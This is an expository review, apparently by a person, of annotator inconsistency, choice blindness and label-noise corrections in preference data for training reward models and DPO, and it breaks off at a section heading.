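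### The 44 identical repeats

The strictest test in PRISM uses only cases where the same person rated the same response from the same model to the same prompt more than once. Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 such cases with scores at least 15 points apart, with an average gap of 35 points. In the most extreme case, an annotator rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" to the message "Hello" three times, with scores of 10, 50 and 100. If the paper counts every pair of scores, this annotator accounts for three of the 44 cases.

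The researchers classified 25 cases (57%) as non-attitudes, 14 (32%) as constructed preferences, 4 (9%) as measurement artifacts and 1 (2%) as a genuine but unsettled preference. In one non-attitude, a correct answer about whether people may bury a geocache, a container hidden for treasure hunters, scored 89 one time and 15 the other. A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model scored 87 and 54. They called this a constructed preference because the reply could seem either balanced or evasive. In one of the artifacts, a reply that only repeated the user's question scored 47 and 1.

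These percentages describe only the inconsistent repeats. If identical repeats were inconsistent as often as the 683 similar pairs, the 44 would come from about 220 repeats, and non-attitudes would make up about 11% of those 220 instead of 57% of the 44. The repeats also weren't a random sample of PRISM, since they arose when someone happened to send the same message again.

Because all 44 cases failed the same test, Ghafouri and colleagues sorted them into categories by content instead, asking among other things whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about it. They classified scores of 100 and 50 for a reply to a thank-you message as a non-attitude, but the same two scores for a reply to a request for a story about chicken and dumplings as a constructed preference. They classified all 18 cases with generic content, such as greetings, as non-attitudes. They see this strong link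 between content and category as support for their scheme, but sorting by content partly created the link. They acknowledge that other researchers might classify borderline cases differently.

A PRISM score may also depend on the other replies on the screen. Participants rated up to four models' replies to their opening message, then two replies at a time from the model they had rated highest. Kirk and colleagues hid the numbers partly to keep scores in one conversation from influencing those in another, but participants could still compare the replies in front of them. The same plain greeting might score higher beside three error messages than beside three warmer greetings. Ghafouri and colleagues matched the message, the reply and the model, but not the competing replies.

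PRISM also records the competing scores, so researchers could check how the greeting ranked each time. If it beat its competitors all three times, the change from 10 to 100 would not affect a reward model trained only on which response won. However, Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that the slider adds some noise to each person's scores because it is more demanding than a simple choice.

### The same request in different words

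Three of the seven PluriHarms pairs test wording more directly, because Ghafouri and colleagues judged that both prompts made the same request:

| Pair | Average scores | Within 15 points | More than 30 points apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where Goldman Sachs executives studied | 6 and 6 | 89% | 5% |
| How to find weaknesses in an app | 48 and 49 | 63% | 22% |
| How to push a nuclear reactor past its safety limits | 80 and 65 | 58% | 24% |

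One person scored the two reactor prompts 100 and 0. But the group as a whole also rated the first prompt 15 points higher, so the two may not have been equivalent. The first asks how to override controls while ignoring alarms. The second asks how to maximise power output while suppressing automatic shutdown, which may sound more like an engineering problem. The paper acknowledges that a single researcher decided which pairs were equivalent.

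The app prompts provide better evidence because their average scores are almost the same, so neither wording seemed more harmful overall, yet more than a fifth of annotators gave them very different scores. But the first prompt specifies that the researcher won't exploit the weaknesses. Some annotators may have rated it less harmful for that reason, while others may have been more worried by a different detail.

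Ghafouri and colleagues also ran their own survey, with only 15 participants. Two of them (about 13%) changed a score by at least 15 points when the wording changed.

### Could inattention explain it?

Ghafouri and colleagues answer the objection that inconsistent annotators were simply not paying attention by saying that inconsistencies persist among people who pass attention checks. Everyone in the PluriHarms data passed such checks, because Li and colleagues excluded the 8 of 108 participants who failed any of the three, which told people to give a score within a certain range. The data therefore can't be used to compare people who passed with people who failed.

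Three checks are also easy to pass. If each check accepts any score from 40 to 60, a person who lapses on 10% of prompts, leaving the slider at a random point, will pass all three 78% of the time.

The harmless Goldman Sachs questions are a better test because they can serve as control items. Five of 100 people scored them more than 30 points apart, as expected if people left the slider at a random point on 4% of prompts. At that lapse rate, only 3% to 4% of people would show gaps this large on the app and reactor prompts, but 22% and 24% did. Five people is a small number, and the sure-bet trials with rats showed that very easy items can understate lapses on harder ones. Still, the lapse rate would have to be several times higher on the technical prompts to explain the difference.

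Skimming could explain more of it. An annotator who skims might notice the alarms in the first reactor prompt but miss the disabled shutdown in the second. The same annotator would pass the attention checks and give sensible scores to the questions about Goldman Sachs.

### What filtering removes

The finding that filtering out inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts, mentioned earlier, uses a different measure of inconsistency. Three language models sorted the PluriHarms prompts into themes, such as self-harm or privacy. For each annotator and theme, Ghafouri and colleagues calculated

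inconsistency ratio = variance of the person's scores within the theme / variance expected for a random set of the person's scores

A ratio well below 1 means that an annotator gives similar scores to prompts on the same theme. But prompts within a theme differ in how harmful they are, so an annotator who gives a low score to a question about gun laws and a high score to a request for help with smuggling guns has a higher ratio than one who gives both a high score.

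The ratio can also make permissive people look inconsistent. Suppose two annotators score every prompt either 0 or 100, each with a fixed idea of what is harmful, and consider a theme whose prompts are more harmful than average:

| Invented annotator | Scores 100 within the theme | Scores 100 across all prompts | Inconsistency ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 90% of prompts | 70% of prompts | 0.43 |
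| Permissive | 50% of prompts | 30% of prompts | 1.19 |

Neither annotator contradicts themselves. The strict one looks consistent because most of their scores within the theme are at the top of the scale, where there is little room to vary. Dividing by a person's usual variance removes this effect only if their scores are just as bunched on other prompts. The permissive annotator would look more consistent in a theme with unusually mild prompts, but themes such as child harm and self-harm probably contain the more serious prompts.

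This may help explain why annotators with higher ratios gave lower harm scores (a correlation of −0.65). The less consistent half scored prompts 13 points lower on average. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that unstable judgements make the overall verdict more permissive. But if the ratio partly measures permissiveness, filtering by it removes a viewpoint along with any unreliable annotators. Demographic and psychological traits barely predicted the ratio, so the filter doesn't seem to remove a particular group, but the people it removes could still share a viewpoint.

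The 18.6% is also uncertain. The researchers repeatedly drew five annotators for each prompt and took a majority vote on whether it scored above 50. The majority vote changed for 17 prompts when they drew only from the more consistent half of annotators, and for 11 when they drew only from the less consistent half. Out of 150 prompts, 17 is 11% and the combined 28 is 18.7%, which suggests that the published percentage adds the two counts.

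Reversals were also unusually likely in this dataset because keeping only the more consistent half of the annotators raises the average score by about 6.6 points, and Li and colleagues deliberately chose many borderline prompts, where a small shift can move the score across 50 and change the verdict. Removing a random half of the annotators would show how many verdicts change without filtering for consistency. To find out whether unreliable annotators cause the remaining reversals, researchers would need to identify them with repeated prompts and compare them with equally permissive annotators who answer consistently.

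### When annotators don't notice a switched choice

An annotator's own earlier choice can also serve as a known answer. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested whether people notice when their choice is switched. Fifty people on Prolific each compared 20 pairs of AI responses. For four of the pairs, the next page showed the response they had rejected, labeled as their choice, and asked them to explain why it was better.

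People objected on only 18 of the 200 switched trials (9%). In one case, a person had chosen an answer that linked Lucifer's title of "morning star" to the planet Venus. When shown the rejected answer, which wrongly called Lucifer a planet, they praised it as specific and accurate.

The method comes from a 2005 experiment in which people chose between photographs of faces and noticed 13% of the times the experimenters switched the photograph they had chosen. Researchers call the failure to notice a switch "choice blindness". Wu argues that it undermines the assumption that annotators have stable preferences they can report.

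The explanations suggest that people remembered more than the 9% implies:

| What the explanation referred to | Share of switched trials |
|---|---|
| The switch itself | 9% |
| The response the person had originally chosen | 34.5% |
| The response they had rejected | 21% |
| Nothing specific to either response | 35.5% |

Language models did the initial sorting, and Wu checked the results by hand. More explanations matched the original choice than the switched one. Nine people never objected during the task but described the switch in a questionnaire afterwards. Some may have noticed but assumed the website had made a mistake, or thought the switch wasn't worth mentioning, so the 9% is better evidence of how often people object than of how often they notice.

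The 9% is also less precise than an estimate from 200 independent trials would be, because all 18 objections came from 11 of the 50 people.

People also chose before the switch, so missing it does not show that the original choice was careless. They may have had little reason to remember which response they picked. Participants agreed with the dataset's labels only 56% of the time, which suggests that many pairs were close calls. A future experiment could include pairs in which one response is garbled text. Anyone who defended the garbled response as their own choice would almost certainly not be reading, whereas accepting a switch between two similar answers could mean that either seemed fine.

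Real annotation platforms don't switch people's choices, and many keep both responses visible, so the experiment is more relevant to the explanations annotators write. A company that asks annotators to justify their choices can't assume that a fluent explanation gives the real reason.

### Why annotators disagree with one another

Individual annotators' inconsistency explains only part of the disagreement in preference data. In the disputed pairs that Zhang, Wang and colleagues examined, taste and vague prompts accounted for more of the disagreement than errors did.

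How much disagreement comes from error depends on the task. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, place tasks on a scale. Tasks such as counting how often a name appears in a document are at one end, where any disagreement means someone is wrong. Tasks with clear instructions but ambiguous items, such as labelling an unclear photograph, are in the middle. Tasks such as identifying sexist language, which require people to draw on their own beliefs and experience, are at the other end. Disagreement on these last tasks is worth keeping, though some of it will still come from slips and unclear instructions.

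Forcing people to agree on subjective tasks can make the results less useful. Kraus and Kroll describe a study of television violence in which detailed rules produced high agreement among annotators. But the rules also put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*, which few viewers would have done.

PluriHarms gives a rough idea of how much annotators' backgrounds contribute to their scores. Features of the prompts, such as the type of harm, explained 27% of the variation in scores. Annotators' demographic and psychological traits explained 2%, or 7% when Li and colleagues allowed for combinations of traits. A model with both prompts and traits explained about 30%. The rest includes features of the prompts that the model missed, personal opinions unrelated to the measured traits, and errors.

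Some of those personal differences are stable. When Li and colleagues gave the language model GPT-4.1 a person's scores for 100 prompts, its predictions of that person's scores for the other 50 were off by an average of 20 points. When they gave it everyone's average scores instead, it was off by 25. If people differed only because of random errors, their own earlier scores would not have improved the predictions. Part of the improvement may come from a person's tendency to use the high or low end of the scale, which is weak evidence about their values.

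Planned repeats would show how much of the remaining variation is error. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5% to 8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items in between. In their example, 500 repeats add $250 to a $5,000 project. They also suggest using clear-cut items to decide how large a difference counts as inconsistent. But scores on clear-cut items cluster at the ends of the scale, as they did for Goldman Sachs. A limit based on those scores would therefore flag many careful annotators on borderline items.

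They consider 15 to 20 repeats enough to judge an individual annotator, which seems optimistic. An annotator who makes the same choice 80% of the time could easily match their first answer on 12 to 19 of 20 repeated comparisons. By the formula for repeat items, those results would imply flip rates from 28% to 3%.

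## Error rates in reward model training

A developer who knows roughly how often annotators err can account for that rate when training a reward model. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) built in an error rate in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, an early demonstration of RLHF. Contractors watched pairs of clips of simulated robots or Atari games, each a second or two long, and picked the clip with the better behaviour. The researchers assumed that contractors answered at random 10% of the time, a figure they seem not to have measured. They reasoned that people have a constant chance of making an error, which does not shrink to zero when one clip is far better.

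Training a reward model minimises a loss, which for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the recorded choice. The table covers cases where the model scores the rejected response higher than the chosen one. The "pull" is how fast the loss grows with the gap between the two scores, which determines how strongly the label changes the model.

| Gap in favour of the rejected response | Loss without the 10% term | Loss with it | Pull without it | Pull with it |
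|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| 3 | 3.0 | 2.4 | 0.95 | 0.44 |
| 5 | 5.0 | 2.9 | 0.99 | 0.11 |
| 10 | 10.0 | 3.0 | 1.00 | 0.001 |

With the error-rate term, the model assigns each answer a probability of at least 5%, so the loss on one label cannot exceed −ln 0.05, or about 3.0. This limits how much a single mistaken label can distort the scores. Similarly, fitting the upper limit of a psychometric function, instead of fixing it at 100%, keeps one missed trial, such as one caused by a blink, from distorting the estimated slope.

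The protection also applies when the model has learned something false. If most annotators mistakenly chose a confident wrong answer and the model scores it 5 points higher than the correct one, the vote of an annotator who checked the facts has only a ninth of its usual effect on the model.

### Training with a flip rate

Later papers usually describe errors by the flip rate ε, so 10% random answers correspond to an ε of 5%. Many of these papers use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO bases a response's score on how much more likely the model has become to produce it since training began.

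Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, devised a loss that cancels the effect of flips on average, for DPO and reward models alike. Let L(A, B) be the ordinary loss when the label says that A beat B. If A is truly better, the label says so with probability 1 − ε and says the opposite with probability ε. The corrected loss L̂ should average out to the loss on a correct label, whichever response is better:

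(1 − ε)·L̂(A, B) + ε·L̂(B, A) = L(A, B)

(1 − ε)·L̂(B, A) + ε·L̂(A, B) = L(B, A)

Multiplying the first equation by 1 − ε and the second by ε, then subtracting, removes L̂(B, A). What remains is

L̂(chosen, rejected) = ((1 − ε)·L(chosen, rejected) − ε·L(rejected, chosen)) / (1 − 2ε)

Suppose the error rate ε is 10% and the model scores A two points above B. The ordinary loss is 0.13 for a label that favours A and 2.13 for one that favours B. The corrected losses are −0.12 and 2.38, respectively. If A is truly better, the corrected losses for nine labels favouring A and one favouring B average 0.13, which equals the ordinary loss on a correct label.

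The correction strengthens the effect of every label on training, including the wrong ones. With ε at 5%, a label that contradicts a gap of 10 has a loss of 10.6, whereas the 10% term caps the loss at 3.0. Robust DPO relies on correct labels outnumbering flipped ones, while the 10% term ignores labels that contradict a very large gap.

With many votes on each pair, the two losses would lead to the same scores. When ε is 5%, both would turn a 70% vote into 72%, as the basic correction does. They can differ because most pairs have only one or a few labels. An older remedy called label smoothing adds a little of the opposite label's loss instead of subtracting it, which turns 70% into 68%. This makes the model less confident but moves its predictions further from the true share.

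Ray Chowdhury and colleagues tested their loss on small language models trained to write positive film reviews. When they reversed 40% of the labels, ordinary DPO scored 0.88 for positive sentiment, label smoothing 0.83 and robust DPO 0.99, the same as training on correct labels. In the version with a separate reward model, the correction raised the score from 0.78 to 0.94. They calculate that training with a flip rate of ε needs roughly 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many comparisons, which is 1.6 times as many at 10% and 25 times as many at 40%.

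### Choosing the rate

In that test the researchers had created the flips and knew how many there were. With real annotators, a wrong rate changes what the model learns. Suppose 70% of votes favour A:

| Assumed flip rate | Estimated share who prefer A | Gap in reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 70% | 0.85 |
| 5% | 72% | 0.96 |
| 10% | 75% | 1.10 |
| 20% | 83% | 1.61 |
| 30% | 100% | no limit |

A stays ahead in every row, but the size of the gap matters too. An AI system trained on these scores will trade one quality against another, such as accuracy against friendliness, according to how much reward each brings. An inflated flip rate distorts these trades because it widens the gap more for large majorities than for small ones. At an assumed rate of 20%, the gap behind a 55% vote grows by a factor of 1.7 and the gap behind a 75% vote by 2.2. Qualities on which annotators nearly agree would gain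 weight relative to those on which they are divided.

Ray Chowdhury and colleagues tried flip rates of 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% on a dataset of helpful and harmless dialogues from Anthropic. They kept 10%, which gave the best agreement with held-out labels. This result is weak evidence about how often annotators err. Held-out labels contain the same errors as the training labels, so a model can agree with them by learning the annotators' shared mistakes. A rate below 10% might also have done better, but they didn't try one.

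In *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) also tune the error rate, because nobody can observe it. Their loss is the same as Christiano and colleagues' apart from a constant. They prove that assuming too high a rate does no harm, provided it stays below one half, and argue that robust DPO lacks this advantage. They assume, however, that one response in each pair is truly preferred with certainty, so overshooting to 100% for that response is harmless. If 28% of people really prefer the other response, overshooting to 100% discards their preference.

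Developers can also estimate the error rate from the comparisons themselves. *Reward misalignment as an opportunity for materials discovery* (2026) fits a reward model to four fifths of the comparisons and estimates the flip rate on the rest, because the training data would give too low an estimate. In effect, the estimate comes from labels that contradict the model where it predicts a large gap. The method works only for rates below one half, since reversing every label and every score would fit the data equally well. It also misses errors the model has learned to predict.

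### Taking the rate from trusted answers

A small set of trusted answers can supply the error rates. Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2018), in *Using Trusted Data to Train Deep Networks*, called their method gold loss correction:

1. Train a model on the untrusted labels, errors included.
2. Run it on the trusted examples. For all examples with the same right answer, average the probabilities the model gives to each possible answer. These averages form a confusion matrix, like the ones for crowd workers.
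3. Train a new model to predict the right answers. Pass its predictions through the matrix before comparing them with the untrusted labels, so that the matrix accounts for the errors.
4. Compare its predictions with the trusted labels directly.

In one test, models classified sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, with 5% of the labels trusted. The error rate, averaged over corruption levels from no labels reversed to all labels reversed, was 25% with the correction and 50% without it. It was 45% when models trained on the trusted labels alone.

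For pairs of AI responses, the matrix contains the rate at which the label favours the second response when the first is better, and the rate at which it favours the first when the second is better. If the two rates are equal, the method amounts to Christiano and colleagues' term with a measured rate instead of the assumed one.

The trusted examples must come from the same distribution as the rest of the data, and gold questions usually don't. The model in step 1 would be confident about the near-certain pairs that Liu and colleagues choose, so the matrix would show few errors. The correction would then apply that low error rate to the hard pairs too.

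No published reward model seems to take its error rates from gold questions that its own annotators answered. The nearest match comes from Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CleanRM*, who use a few clean labels from expert audits or repeated annotation. They work with yes-or-no feedback on single responses, such as likes, instead of pairs. A second model predicts two flip rates for each response: μ, the chance that a good response gets a bad mark, and ν, the chance that a bad one gets a good mark. If r is the recorded mark, 1 or 0, the recovered mark is

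(r − ν)/(1 − μ − ν)

Training adjusts the rates until the recovered marks match the clean marks on similar responses. The reward model then learns from a two-rate version of the robust loss. Pan and colleagues report that this approach beats existing methods, and say that nobody can generally identify a separate error rate for each response without clean labels.

Defining a clean label also means choosing whose preference counts as right. To illustrate noise, Pan and colleagues show two appropriate replies, one offering practical help and the other reassurance. They suppose that the true preference is for practical help, so an annotator who values reassurance more counts as a source of noise. Correcting for that noise would remove a difference in taste.

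Even with suitable trusted data, the rates may be hard to estimate accurately. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) warns that reward modelling methods that rely on estimated error matrices can be brittle.

### What easy gold questions leave open

The error rate on easy gold questions can greatly understate how often annotators choose the lower-value option. In an invented example, annotators lapse on 10% of comparisons, and β times the difference in value between A and B is 1. By the choice formula, the share who choose B, the lower-value option, is 0.05 + 0.90·σ(−1), or 29%. On gold questions with obvious answers, the same annotators choose wrongly 5% of the time.

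The gold questions fix λ, which explains 5 of the 29 percentage points. The other 24 come from annotators who read both responses and chose B. They may have misjudged the pair, or they may like B better:

| Explanation of the 24 points | Would prefer A after careful study | Correct flip rate for this pair |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone prefers A, but attentive annotators misjudge the pair 27% of the time | 100% | 29% |
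| 15% prefer B, and attentive annotators misjudge the pair 17% of the time | 85% | 20% |
| 27% prefer B, and attentive annotators never misjudge the pair | 73% | 5% |

A developer who uses an error rate of 5% in the first case treats misjudgements as evidence that B is nearly as good. A developer who uses 29% in the last case would count every vote for B as a mistake.

To find out how often attentive annotators misjudge, the developer needs gold questions whose responses differ in quality by known, graded amounts. An expert could plant one, two or four similar mistakes in copies of a verified response. If each mistake adds 1 to the product of β and the value difference, annotators will choose the flawed copy 29%, 16% and 7% of the time. The level at which the error rate stops falling gives λ, and the speed of the fall gives β in units of planted mistakes. This method assumes that two mistakes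 are twice as bad as one. Tasks with a known reward, which the next section covers, can avoid that assumption.

Graded factual questions still don't show which annotators prefer B on a question of taste. Repeating the pair would help. If misjudgements are independent, about 41% of annotators would change their answer in the first case and about 10% in the last. Repeats would still miss mistakes that annotators make consistently.

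*WorldJen* (2026), a benchmark for AI systems that generate video, is a rare source of data on both how often an annotator repeats their own choices and how often different annotators agree. One annotator judged all 750 pairs of videos twice and made the same choice 89.7% of the time, which implies a random error rate of about 5% per judgement. Different annotators agreed on only 66.9% of pairs. If everyone were as consistent as this annotator, random errors would explain less than a third of the disagreement, and the rest would come from differences in taste or mistakes that annotators make consistently. But this estimate relies on one annotator, who may not be typical. They rated one video "much better" in 56.5% of comparisons, while the least emphatic annotator did so in 5.2%.

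### Finding flipped labels in the data

Several recent methods look for individual flipped labels, relying on the fact that a label is more likely to be an error when it contradicts a large gap. With ε at 5% and a gap of 5, about 89% of the labels that contradict the model are flips. With a gap of 1, as in the example above, 13% are flips, and the rest are genuine preferences for the response that fewer people favour.

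More data of the same kind would not solve this, because each pair would still have only one label. In *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026) calculate how accurately any method could tell whether a label was flipped, assuming the true gap is known and the label is equally likely to be flipped or correct. With one label per pair, even the best method is wrong with probability 1/(1 + e^gap), which is 27% for a gap of 1 and 5% for a gap of 3.

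*PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) gives each pair three weights, for the possibilities that its label is correct, flipped or a tie. The weights depend on how strongly the model in training agrees with the label, compared with its agreement on other pairs. They determine the mix of three losses used in training, one that reinforces the label, one that reverses it and one that discourages any large gap between the two responses. When Cho and colleagues swapped 20% of the labels, a swapped pair had a higher "flipped" weight than an unswapped one about 73% of the time. They caution that this figure doesn't measure accuracy exactly, because the unswapped pairs may contain natural annotation errors.

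Luo and colleagues' method gives each label a single weight, from 1 (trust it) through ½ (ignore it) to 0 (reverse it). A penalty keeps the weight at 1 unless the model clearly disagrees with the label. They tested both methods in a simulation where flips occurred only on clear-cut pairs, and then their own on a language model with flips at random:

| Test | Method | Flips detected | Correct labels wrongly flagged |
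|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, clear-cut pairs | PLC-DPO | 99% | 15% |
| Simulation, clear-cut pairs | Reliability weights | 95% | 0.8% |
| Language model, random flips | Reliability weights | 30–31% | 11–13% |

At the rates in the last row, if 100 of 1,000 labels are flipped, the method catches about 30 of them but also flags about 100 correct labels, so three out of four flags would be wrong. For this reason, Luo and colleagues only reduce the weight of suspicious labels in a language model rather than reverse them.

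PLC-DPO and reliability weights nevertheless produced better responses than ordinary or robust DPO. Each model was trained with 30% of labels flipped, and a reward model then compared its responses with those of a model trained by ordinary DPO on the original labels. The win rate was 35% for ordinary DPO, 40% for robust DPO (which was given the true flip rate), 54% for PLC-DPO and 55% for reliability weights.

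Finding flipped labels cannot fully explain why PLC-DPO and Luo and colleagues' own method outperform ordinary DPO. Luo and colleagues calculate that PLC-DPO's corrections fell on flipped pairs no more often than chance, yet it did as well as their method. Both methods also beat ordinary DPO when nobody had flipped any labels. They may work partly by restraining overconfident training, so a better AI system does not show that the method used to train it can tell errors from preferences.

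### Why injected errors are easier than human ones

In most of these experiments, researchers reverse labels at random and treat the original labels as correct. A random flip is as likely on an obvious pair as on a close one, and doesn't depend on length, tone or subject. The model can therefore still learn the right pattern from the correct labels, and the flipped labels are noticeably inconsistent with it. Human errors, however, are concentrated on hard pairs, and many people make the same ones.

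Luo and colleagues simulated part of this difference by making flips depend on a feature unrelated to the true preference. The average error in their method's estimate of that preference was 53% of the preference's size, compared with 38% when flips were random. With correct labels, it would have been about 17%. In an annotation project, such a feature might be response length. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) models the chance of a flip from response length and the size of the reward gap, on the grounds that long responses are more tiring to compare.

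Errors can also favour one side. Qu, Li and Yuan (2026), in *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization Under Noisy Preference Labels*, describe this with two flip rates:

q = (1 − ε₀)·η + ε₁·(1 − η)

Here η is the true share of annotators who prefer A, q is the share of votes recorded for A, ε₀ is the chance that a preference for A is recorded as a vote for B, and ε₁ is the chance of the reverse. In an invented example, A is confident, B is cautious, and half the annotators prefer each. If ε₀ is 5% and ε₁ is 25%, A gets 60% of the votes. Correcting for both kinds of error with their average rate of 15% would raise the estimate to 64%, further from the true 50%.

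To avoid needing clean labels, Qu and colleagues translate prompts into Chinese and back, then favour weights that keep the model's choice the same for both versions. A model that has learned to score confident answers higher would pass this test, because it would also score them higher after translation. Their experiments flipped labels at random, which does not create such a bias.

A consistent minority is another problem for methods that treat contradicted labels as errors. If 27% of annotators prefer B on every pair and nobody errs, a perfectly trained reward model will contradict 27% of the labels. *RLTHF* (2025) trained reward models on two sets of human comparisons, then reversed the labels the models contradicted, which made up 25% of one set and 20% of the other. Language models trained on the altered sets improved more than those trained on the originals. Some of the reversed labels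 were probably errors, but reversing sincere minority votes would also make the data easier to learn from, and might lead a judge who shares the majority's taste to rate the models higher.

Judging whole annotators instead of single labels can make it harder to separate mistakes from genuine preferences. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (Hosseini, Abdolali et al., 2026) estimates a separate β for each expert who compares the behaviour of simulated robots. β can be negative, so the method can reverse the choices of an expert who consistently opposes the others, which is useful against sabotage. The method assumes that reliable experts outnumber adversarial ones, and in simulations that met this condition it found the right direction about 99% of the time. But if 70 annotators preferred short answers and 30 preferred long ones, the method would treat the 30 as saboteurs and count their votes for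 long answers as votes for short ones.

### Errors that depend on knowledge

An annotator can be reliable on one subject and unreliable on another. *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback* adjusts the Bradley–Terry model for how well an annotator's choices should match their true preferences, given their knowledge and judgement. In a test where annotators were likely to be unreliable, the resulting models gave more weight to qualities such as factual accuracy than models trained with existing methods did.

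Suppose an annotator has a β of 2 for recipes and 0.2 for drug doses, and the difference in value between the two answers is 1 in both cases. They choose the better recipe 88% of the time and the better medical answer 55% of the time. A reward model with a single β of 1 would score the medical answers as almost equally good, with a gap of 0.2. A model with the right β for each subject would estimate a gap of 1 for both.

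Those values of β can be learned or specified in advance. Hosseini and colleagues describe a method by Czempin and colleagues that learns the reward together with each annotator's expertise in different contexts, then uses trusted validation data to choose among the trained models. Daniels and colleagues specified the expertise of simulated teachers in advance and left estimating it as a separate problem.

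Gold questions with planted errors could provide the estimates for each subject, but a low β is hard to measure. If annotators choose the accurate answer in 55 of 100 pairs about drug doses, the standard error is 5 percentage points. One standard error either way gives a β between 0 and 0.4, so a 55% vote on an ordinary medical pair could mean any gap from 0.5 upward.

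## Calibrating human error on tasks with a known reward

Planting one, two or four mistakes in a response measures β only if two mistakes are twice as bad as one. Researchers can avoid this assumption by giving people a goal and telling them how many points each outcome is worth. If participants know that a blue square earns three points and a red one loses two, researchers can calculate exactly how far any choice falls short of the best one.

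Most research of this kind comes from value learning, which tries to infer what people want from what they do. It usually involves people steering a simulated robot or car. As with preference data, a surprising choice may reflect an unusual goal or a mistake in pursuing an ordinary one.

### Many goals fit the same behaviour

Suppose an annotator chooses the longer of two responses 80% of the time. She may prefer long responses and usually choose accordingly, prefer short responses but usually choose against her preference, or not care about length and pick the longer response out of habit. All three explanations predict the same choices, so collecting more of these comparisons would not show which one is right.

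*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that this problem is general. It divides a person into a goal and a planner, the procedure that turns goals into actions, and shows that for any goal, some planner produces the observed behaviour. One such planner ignores the goal and always produces that behaviour. More observations don't help, because the proof already assumes that the observer knows what the person would do in every situation.

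Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the common scientific practice of preferring the simplest explanation does not work for inferring a person's goal from their behaviour. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes both the goal and the planner. Running the planner on the goal reproduces the behaviour, so no explanation can be much shorter than a program for the behaviour itself. Some absurd explanations come very close to this minimum. One is that the person has no goal and simply behaves that way. Another is that their only goal is to do exactly what they do, and they achieve it perfectly.

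A realistic explanation is probably longer, because it has to specify people's biases. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of human planning would have to include the size of every such effect. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the realistic explanation is longer and give informal arguments for it. Program length also depends on the programming language, so they have to assume a language with no special shortcuts for describing human goals.

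They also conclude, without relying on the conjecture, that simplicity can't distinguish someone who pursues a goal sensibly from someone who wants the opposite and consistently fails to get it. Reversing both the goal and the planner leaves the behaviour unchanged and adds very little to the program's length.

Yet people judge one another's goals all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that we share assumptions about what people tend to want and what counts as a reasonable attempt to get it. They call these assumptions "normative" and argue that we can't learn them from observation alone.

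A known goal adds information that Eva's ordinary choices lack. Suppose a researcher asks her to pick the shorter response in one set of pairs and the longer response in another:

| Explanation of Eva's ordinary choices | When asked for the shorter response | When asked for the longer response |
|---|---|---|
| Likes long responses and usually serves her goal | Picks the shorter 80% of the time | Picks the longer 80% of the time |
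| Likes short responses and usually defeats her goal | Picks the longer 80% of the time | Picks the shorter 80% of the time |
| Doesn't care, and picks the longer from habit | Picks the longer 80% of the time | Picks the longer 80% of the time |

The two tasks together separate the three explanations only if people pursue their own goals in much the same way as assigned ones. Eva might pursue assigned goals sensibly but fall back on habit when choosing for herself, which would also produce the results in the first row.

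### Fitting β to assigned goals

The simplest version of this approach estimates a single number. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, tested it on simulated people in a grid with four colours of tile, each worth a certain number of points. The simulated people could demonstrate a route, choose between two routes, or stop a robot partway along one. For each kind of feedback, the method has three steps:

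1. Assign four random sets of point values and collect five answers for each.
2. Find the β that makes these 20 answers most probable.
3. Collect five answers about a set of point values that the robot doesn't know, and use the fitted β to infer it.

When the simulated people followed the choice formula, the fitted β was off by only 0.05 to 0.06 on average, and the robot performed about as well as if it had known the true value. Assuming a β of 1 for everyone worked much worse when people were noisier than that but did little harm when they were more precise.

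An invented example shows why overestimating β is worse. A robot considers two goals equally likely. Option A is worth one point more than option B under the true goal and one point less under the other. A person chooses between the options five times. Each choice of A multiplies the robot's odds on the true goal by e^β, and each choice of B divides them by e^β.

| Person's β | β the robot assumes | Choices | Probability the robot gives the true goal |
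|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 2 for A, 3 for B | 40% |
| 0.4 | 4 | 2 for A, 3 for B | 2% |
| 4 | 4 | 5 for A | almost 100% |
| 4 | 0.4 | 5 for A | 88% |

The careless person in the first two rows is right only 60% of the time, so there is about a one in three chance that most of their five choices will be wrong. A robot that overestimates β then becomes almost certain of the wrong goal. A robot that underestimates β for a careful person still favours the right goal, but with less confidence. Ghosal and colleagues prove that when a person chooses badly, the probability of that choice under the true goal falls exponentially as the assumed β rises. They advise researchers who can't estimate β well to err on the low side.

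Underestimating β also causes problems. It made the inferred point values less accurate, even when the robot's routes were still good, and it can lead the robot to ask the wrong kind of question. Careful people reveal most by demonstrating a route, but careless people often demonstrate one of the many routes from which the robot can learn little about the goal. A comparison can limit them to two routes from which it would learn a lot. In one simulation, comparisons had a β of 10 and demonstrations a β of 0.1, and a robot that assumed a β of 1 for both learned less because it chose its questions badly.

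The advice also applies less directly to reward models for AI responses. Ghosal and colleagues fixed the overall size of the point values, so rescaling them couldn't compensate for an error in β. Most reward models have no fixed scale, so overestimating β is a danger mainly when a developer does it for some annotators or subjects but not others.

### When one number is not enough

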